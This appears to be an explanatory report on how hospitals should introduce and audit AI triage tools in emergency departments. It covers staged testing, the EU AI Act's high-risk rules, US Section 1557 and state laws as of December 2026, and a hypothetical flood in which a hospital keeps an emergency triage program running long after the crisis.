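| Silent trial | The tool rates new patients, but nurses don't see the ratings | How nurses react to it |
| Supervised use | Nurses see the rating and can overrule it | What happens when nurses have no time to overrule it |
| Continuing audit | Staff keep checking a sample of ratings | How patients would have done without the tool |

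The order limits the number of people at risk while the hospital knows least, since the ratings don't affect care until the third stage.

A silent trial can show more than a tool's average accuracy. A department with 200 patients a day sees about 36,500 in six months. If 5% are critically ill, that is about 1,800 people, enough to detect an improvement of about four percentage points, like the one Taylor and colleagues reported. If one patient in 1,000 has a slow internal bleed, the trial will include about 36 of them. The tool could miss nearly all 36 and still have a good average, and the researchers will notice this only if they sort the errors by diagnosis.

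Supervised use could begin with a version that can only raise patients' priority, as in one of the two designs for SERP. This version can't directly give a sick patient too low a rating, though raising some patients may push others back. Nurses should record each time they overrule the tool and why. If they never overrule it, either their check is a formality or the tool is very good, and the hospital should find out which.

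A nurse could audit the tool by examining ten randomly chosen low-rated patients a day, soon after it rates them. At five minutes each, this takes 50 minutes. If 2% of low ratings are dangerously wrong, the nurse will find about six a month. If a new illness or a software update raises the rate to 6%, the nurse will find about 18, an increase the hospital would be unlikely to mistake for chance. The people who read these results should include triage nurses and somebody with the power to switch the tool off. Neither the company that sells the tool nor the manager whose budget depends on it should be the only judge.

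Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues add that their plan is proportionate only because SERP informs a nurse who still decides. Using the score to determine a patient's care would need much stronger evidence. An overwhelmed hospital can start using the score this way without announcing it, once its nurses only have time to agree with it.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the most specific rule. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet extra requirements. These include rules on data, documentation, human oversight and registration, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026).

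The requirements don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU amended the law in 2026 to postpone the start dates, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had been published by October 2026.

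A triage program that counts as a medical device may fall under either date. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify such programs under the rules for products if they meet certain conditions, and under the Annex III route otherwise. That would suggest August 2028 for many clinical tools. Osborne Clarke thinks both routes apply side by side, which would suggest the earlier date. The guidelines are a draft and won't bind anyone, so hospitals can't be sure which date applies. Medical device law applies to these tools in the meantime.

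The draft is clearer about which tools count as high-risk. A program that ranks emergency patients is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. One that schedules appointments isn't covered, and one that only shows rescuers where casualties are and how warm they are is exempt because it doesn't rank them. Osborne Clarke also points out that a tool remains high-risk even if a clinician reviews its output. This is sensible, since the review may be cursory when forty people are waiting.

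The United States has no comparable list. Instead, a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (Federal Register, 2024) forbids the health providers it covers from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools" (McDermott Will & Emery, *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*). These include tools for screening, predicting risk and making clinical decisions (Fierce Healthcare, *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*).

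Hospitals also have to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The program Taylor and colleagues studied in three American departments uses age and sex, so this duty would apply to it. The duty might not cover a program that lowers a patient's priority for being a "frequent visitor", because that label isn't a protected characteristic, even if it is mostly given to disabled people.

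Two changes in 2026 affect the rule. In June the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that a court had struck down the parts on gender identity, though its headline described the core protections as still in effect. In July HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI, an older civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that those regulations had covered policies that were discriminatory in effect as well as in purpose.

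It is unclear how far the July change weakens the rule on decision tools, which rests on a different law. The distinction between effect and purpose matters a lot for software, though, because a law that covered only deliberate discrimination would miss most of what can go wrong. Hardly anyone designs a triage program to harm Black patients, and nobody intended the errors in the SOFA score.

Some American states limit the use of AI in place of a clinician's judgement. A California law in force since January 2025 lets insurers use AI to review requests for care, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it creates. None of these laws sets a minimum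 time for making or checking a decision. A triage nurse who approved a rating every 2.7 minutes would satisfy a rule of this kind, but it would give her patients little protection. California's limits on the number of patients per nurse address that problem more directly, but the state relaxed them during the pandemic.

### A tool switched on for a flood

Suppose a river floods a European town in December 2025. The roads are under water, the neighbouring hospital has closed, and three of the six triage nurses at the remaining hospital can't get to work. By evening, 120 people are waiting. The hospital's emergency plan allows it to use a triage program that it has tested on old records if more than 12 people are waiting per nurse. In this ratio, posts the hospital has chosen to leave empty count as if they were filled. Permission to use the program lasts 14 days, and managers may renew it.

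After two months the roads are open and the neighbouring hospital is working again. But the three nurses, whose homes were destroyed, have moved away. The hospital could replace them at the going wage within four months. It doesn't advertise the posts, because the waiting room seems manageable without them. In December 2026 the program is still rating every patient.

| | First day | Two months | One year |
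|---|---|---|---|
| People waiting at the busiest hour | 120 | 45 | 45 |
| Nurses on duty | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Posts the hospital chose not to fill | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| People waiting per nurse, by the plan's count | 40 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Trigger | Reached | Reached | Not reached |

On the first day, the hospital meets the conditions easily. It didn't cause the flood, the trigger is a number it set in advance, and with the roads closed it can't transfer patients or bring in other staff. The hospital's weak point is testing, since a program that did well on old records may do badly with people who have been in cold water for hours. That is a reason to have the three nurses examine, as time allows, the patients the program would keep waiting.

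The case is harder to judge after two months. The flood is over, but the nurses left because of it, and no manager could have replaced them in a few weeks. The hospital can fairly renew the exception while it recruits. But it isn't recruiting, so it is already failing in its duty to restore normal care, although the effects won't show until the summer.

The hospital could have had six nurses again by about June 2026. Since then, the shortage has continued because the hospital decided not to advertise, although hiring three nurses was always available as a less harmful option. Nobody renewed the exception after the first 14 days. The managers can't blame the flood when they answer the family of a patient whom the program wrongly rated in November 2026.

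Switching the program off tomorrow would still leave the patients in the waiting room worse off. The hospital should advertise the posts, tell patients how it sorts them, and begin the tests it skipped. It can no longer run a simple silent trial, because the nurses are used to seeing the program's ratings. Instead, it can hide the rating for ten randomly chosen patients a day until a nurse has rated them, then compare both ratings with what each patient turned out to need. It also has records of about 73,000 visits since the flood that nobody has checked for missed cases.

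The AI Act puts little pressure on the hospital to do any of this. Its high-risk requirements haven't started, and the European Commission says, in a passage about banks, that systems already in service on the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the same applies to hospitals, a program switched on for a flood in 2025 and never switched off could avoid the requirements for years. The original Act set a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which might apply to a public hospital's program. The exemption would give hospitals a reason to keep using an old version, since a major update would end it.
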